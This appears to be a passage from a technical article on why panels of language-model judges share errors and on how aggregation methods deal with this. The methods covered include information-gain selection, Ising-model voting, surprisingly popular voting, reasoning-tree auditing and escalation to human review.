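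The test misses consistent errors. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also accept the true claim, which shows that their false agreement rate is at least 6%. In the other four, they reject the true claim, so the test can't distinguish their answers from those of two models that are right.

Gorbett and colleagues tried the test on 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models tended to answer yes, which produces extra contradictions. After the researchers corrected for this, the test revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the test could prove only 2% to 11% false.

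The test can give a low result even when two models share many errors. A model trained to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the test has almost nothing to detect. The test also requires someone to write the opposite claims, and its guarantee fails if both claims in a pair are true.

### Does a different family help?

Combining models from different developers can make their errors less correlated, but it may not reduce false agreement much. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which used a probe to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, it lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. False agreement was 9.8% within model families and 8.9% between them. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher between families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within them.

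This follows from the formula. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. False agreement also varied far more among individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, than among families, so testing particular pairs on labelled questions is more useful than checking who made the models.

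Changing the model family reduces shared errors more than changing the prompt. Among the 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE*, errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so a new prompt for a model already on the panel added little. But picking the best model from each family can make errors more correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, and the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Going from nine judges to seven explains only part of the drop. An effective vote count of 1.93 implies that the average correlation also rose, from 0.39 to about 0.44, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

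### Choosing models by what they add

If errors were independent, the best group of five models would simply be the five most accurate, as Turkmen and colleagues prove. With correlated errors, a less accurate model can be the better addition. Their method, *greedy selection by information gain*, builds the group one model at a time:

1. Collect every candidate's answers to yes-or-no questions with known answers.
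2. Start with the model whose answers reveal the most about the truth.
3. Add the model whose answers most reduce the uncertainty that remains once the answers of the models already chosen are known.
4. Repeat step 3 until the group reaches the size the budget allows.

One bit of information settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. A model that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits. An exact copy adds nothing, while an independent model that is right only 70% of the time adds 0.08 bits.

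Turkmen and colleagues tested selection by information gain on medical questions with twelve models. In one run, the method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini was ten percentage points less accurate than GPT-5-chat. Picking by accuracy alone filled the first four places with OpenAI models. On average, the groups of five chosen by information gain were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Another method, which penalised similar answers, selected weak models such as GPT-4.1 nano, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

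These gains are small for five times as many model calls. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong 16.9% of the time in that run. The method also needs a lot of labelled data, because the program combines the answers by looking up how often each pattern of yes and no went with each true answer. In a second test, on general knowledge, 13 models could produce 8,192 patterns, but the program had only 8,000 labelled examples to learn from. The error rate was 14.1% with six models and about 17.1% with all 13.

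The compression measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* offers a way to choose models without labelled questions. It starts from the *normalised compression distance* between two models' responses to the same open-ended prompt:

$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

C(x) is the size of response x after compression, and C(xy) is the size of both responses compressed together. If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance is 0.6. If they had nothing in common, they would compress to 900 bytes together, and the distance would be 1. To adjust for length and choice of characters, the researchers shuffle the characters in each response, recalculate the distance, and remove the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance predicts.

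They then scored all 501,942 groups of five from their 38 models and took the 200 most diverse. Over ten benchmarks, a majority vote in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 in random groups of similar accuracy. The diverse groups also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no three models agreed. When at least four of the five had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions than the random groups and were no more accurate on those they answered.

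The comparison shows that diversity helps among equally accurate groups, and a designer still needs some test of accuracy to identify them. It doesn't show that a diverse group beats the most accurate model or the five most accurate models.

### Mixing models or sampling the best one

Making a group of models more diverse often lowers their average accuracy, because adding different models usually means adding weaker ones. Researchers disagree about this trade-off in *Mixture-of-Agents*, a method in which several models answer a question and another model reads their answers and writes a new one. The process can repeat in several layers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* that a mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

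Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the mixing was responsible. They replaced the six different models with six answers from the best of them, WizardLM-2, and kept everything else the same. The score rose from 59.1% to 65.7%. WizardLM-2 alone scored 53.1%, while the six models averaged 37.3%, so the mixture gave the final model much weaker answers to work from.

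Specialised models gave a similar result. Li and colleagues took three small models, one best at general knowledge, one at code and one at mathematics, and tried 13 mixtures of them. On each subject, six answers from the specialist in that subject beat every mixture. Across about 70 combinations per subject, accuracy and diversity were both associated with better results, but accuracy mattered more. On the code test, a rise of one standard deviation in the models' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for the same rise in diversity.

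Mixing models helped in some cases. When the three subjects were shuffled together and the system had no way to select the right specialist, the best mixture scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for the best single model. In another test, the final model had already combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B. Adding answers from Llama 3.1-8B, which was about equally accurate, raised the score by around 2%, while adding answers from a model five points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5%.

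All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results concern a model that rewrites answers, not a vote. They still suggest why Turkmen and colleagues could benefit from a weaker model when the mixtures often couldn't. A lookup table built from labelled data uses a weak model's answer only where it has proved informative, whereas a model given six answers has to choose among them without that data. Without labelled data, it is safer to mix only models of similar accuracy. Sampling from the best model requires knowing which one it is, and when that is unknown, mixing reduces the risk of relying on a poor one.

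### Why a weighted vote can misread agreement

Another approach keeps the panel as it is and changes how the program interprets the votes. Log-odds weights are correct only if errors are independent once the truth is known. Suppose six judges decide whether a comment is toxic, and half of all comments are:

- If the comment is harmless, each judge independently calls it toxic 30% of the time.
- If it is toxic, there is an 80% chance that its meaning is plain, and each judge then calls it toxic 90% of the time.
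- In the other 20% of toxic comments, the insult is an allusion that all the judges tend to miss, and each calls it toxic only 10% of the time.

Each judge correctly labels 74% of toxic comments and 70% of harmless ones. If all six vote "harmless", a weighted vote that uses these figures and treats the judges as independent gives odds of about 380 to 1 that the comment is harmless. The true odds are about 1.1 to 1. Six independent judges would almost never all miss a toxic comment, but these six do whenever they don't recognize the allusion.

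Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a rule that assumes independent votes can keep failing on a fixed share of cases however many judges there are, even when every judge is better than chance. In the same setting, a rule that correctly accounts for how the votes depend on each other approaches perfect accuracy as the panel grows.

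Their remedy borrows the *Ising model* from physics, where it describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to line up. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if not. When the true answer is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Bigr)$$

The number hⱼ describes how readily judge j votes yes. Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together and negative if they tend not to. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of yes:

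$$b_0+\sum_j a_jJ_j+\sum_{j<k}b_{jk}J_jJ_k$$

The first two parts form an ordinary weighted vote with a starting value b₀. The last part adds or subtracts an amount for each pair of judges that both vote yes. If the judges depend on each other in the same way whether the truth is yes or no, these pair terms cancel out. A weighted vote is then the best rule, but its weights must account for the correlation as well as each judge's accuracy.

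Balasubramanian and colleagues construct an example with three judges in which the Ising model gives "yes" a probability of 3.8%. Combining the judges' individual error rates as if their errors were independent gives 96.8%, even though each rate is exactly right. The example is extreme, since two of the three judges are wrong more often than right.

The program fits the model without labels by alternating between estimating the true answers and re-estimating the judges' tendencies. Balasubramanian and colleagues tried this on a panel of six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B, two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-R1. The panel judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was accurate.

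| Task | Equal vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same dependence for yes and no | Ising, separate dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These are large gains, but the method needs data. When dependence is modelled separately for yes and no, there are 30 pairwise values to estimate for six judges and 72 for nine. The results above used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task, and the Ising models beat the weighted vote reliably only once there were enough items and judges. In this form, the method handles only yes-or-no questions, and the paper's main comparison does not include the best single judge.

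### What the pattern of answers reveals

Other rules use how often the agents' answers occur together. The best known is *surprisingly popular voting*, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017. It asks people for their answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. For example, many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong. "Harrisburg" is therefore more popular than predicted, so it can win with a minority of the votes.

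Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models. Their program works out the predictions from a large set of unlabelled questions instead of asking for them. It counts how often one model gives a certain answer when another gives a certain answer. They found that the rule does worse than an ordinary vote under their assumptions, so they reversed part of it. Their *inverse surprising popularity* rule predicts each model's vote from the answers that the other models did not give.

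Suppose two agents always answer yes-or-no questions correctly and two guess at random. On one question, the reliable agents answer yes and the guessers answer no, so the vote is tied. Across many questions, the reliable agents always agree with each other, and every other pair agrees about half the time.

| Rule | Predicted votes for yes | Actual votes for yes | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
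| Surprisingly popular | 2.33 | 2 | No |
| Inverse | 1.67 | 2 | Yes |

The original rule discounts the reliable agents' agreement because it is expected, while the inverse rule counts it as a sign of competence. Over all the votes these four agents could cast, the inverse rule is always right, an ordinary vote is right 87.5% of the time, and the original rule is right 75% of the time.

But the inverse rule doesn't distinguish competence from copying. If the two agents that always agree were copies of a single guesser, the counts would be the same, and the rule would favour them just as strongly. Ai and colleagues' main theorem excludes this case by assuming that errors are independent, an assumption that Balasubramanian and colleagues name as a weakness.

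In practice, the inverse rule improved accuracy only slightly. With four strong models, it raised accuracy over an equal vote from 89.3% to 90.0% on MMLU, and from 72.2% to 73.3% on predicting which response people prefer. It beat the equal vote in 46 of 48 combinations of models and tasks. On the MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, it raised accuracy from 17.2% to 18.7%, a much smaller gain than from weights based on estimated accuracy. With all eight models, including the weaker ones, it scored 87.9% on MMLU, below the 89.3% from an equal vote of the four strong models.

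### Can better counting recover the loss?

Kohli's results are less encouraging. On MNLI, weighting the judges by accuracy closed only 0.2 points of the 22-point gap between the panel and independent judges, even though the weights came from labelled items. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels, lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. The best stable result was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap. A method that uses the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than an equal vote on AlphaNLI.

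Ai and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Their gains with strong models are around one percentage point, similar to Kohli's best result. These gains look larger only because Ai and colleagues use an equal vote as the baseline instead of independent judges.

The Ising results are harder to reconcile with Kohli's because they exceed the equal vote by eight to ten points. One explanation is that Kohli tested no method that lets the dependence between judges vary with the true answer. The tasks also differ, and shared errors may be more regular in some than in others. Neither study settles the matter, but fitting an Ising model to Kohli's nine judges would test it directly.

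Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel with 2.2 effective votes is too strong as a general limit. The effective number of votes doesn't determine a panel's accuracy, and dependence between votes can carry information, as it does when all six judges miss an allusion. The 11% figure describes the methods Kohli tested. The error floor for equally correlated models is a firmer limit, because no rule can recover information that the votes don't contain.

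### Auditing the point where reasoning diverges

All the rules so far look only at the answers. *AgentAuditor*, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, looks at the reasoning instead:

1. A program splits each agent's written reasoning into steps.
2. It merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, which produces a tree. Agents share a branch as long as they reason alike, and the tree forks where they part.
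3. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the branch with the better support, checking its arithmetic, logic and assumptions.
4. The program follows that branch to the next fork and repeats step 3 until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several promising branches open, so that one bad choice doesn't rule out the right answer.

In one word problem about pizzas, the auditor rejected a branch that included someone named Kate in the headcount, because nothing in the problem supported counting her. A mistake like this is easier to see in a single step than in a finished answer.

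An auditor may favour the branch with more agents on it. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches, chosen so that it couldn't tell which was right from the number of agents on each. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, replacing the majority vote with the auditor raised accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points. The next table separates questions that the majority got right from those that only a minority got right. AMC is a set of competition mathematics problems.

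| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge that reads every full answer | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Auditing sometimes overturns a correct majority, so it improves accuracy overall only if enough questions have a correct minority. At the GSM8K rates, the break-even point is about four questions with a correct minority for every 100 with a correct majority. At the AMC rates, it is about ten.

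The audit used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge that read everything. The agents' own answers took additional tokens. Yang and colleagues tested only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gains shrank as the models improved. On GSM8K, the gains were 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B. The method also can't help when all the agents make the same mistake, because the tree then has no fork at that point.

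### Tests and proofs

A check from outside the panel doesn't depend on how many agents agree. Tests can check a program, and software can verify a formal proof step by step. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its runs, ten independent runs will include at least one correct solution about 89% of the time. A perfect check would find it, while a vote would usually fail if the wrong solutions agree. Li and colleagues note that repeated sampling works especially well in mathematics and code because such checks are available there.

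A check helps only if it covers what matters. A program with a fault that affects one input in a thousand has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had each passed that many, yet they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If the same model writes both the program and its tests, a misreading of the task can end up in both. Similarly, a proof checker confirms that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement expresses what the person meant to ask.

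Writing good tests or formal statements also takes work. Many questions, such as whether a contract clause counts as a penalty, can't be checked automatically.

### Passing cases to people

The remaining option for such questions is to ask a person, but it is hard to choose which cases to pass on. The natural rule is to pass on those where the agents disagree. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, so a person would have to review most of them. That review would cover about 251 of the panel's 280 errors and miss the remaining 29 or so, which are among the 319 unanimous items.

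A system can also use a single model's confidence to decide when to ask a person. *Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 method by Jung, Brahman and Choi that Kohli cites, does this and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with human judgment.

Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on two models' internal activity to rank the claims that both models accept by how likely they are to be false. In the top tenth of this ranking, 31% to 48% of the claims were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. A reviewer with limited time would therefore find several times as many shared errors by checking the top-ranked claims first.

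The detector needs labelled examples and access to the models' internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. When given a false claim and a true claim that both models accept, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only about 65% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Using both models' internals worked no better than using those of the better model alone, and a probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones outperformed the detector.

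A person who reviews a random sample of 100 unanimous MNLI items can expect to find about nine errors. That is too few to correct the panel, but enough to show that unanimous answers are wrong far more often than they would be if the agents' errors were independent.
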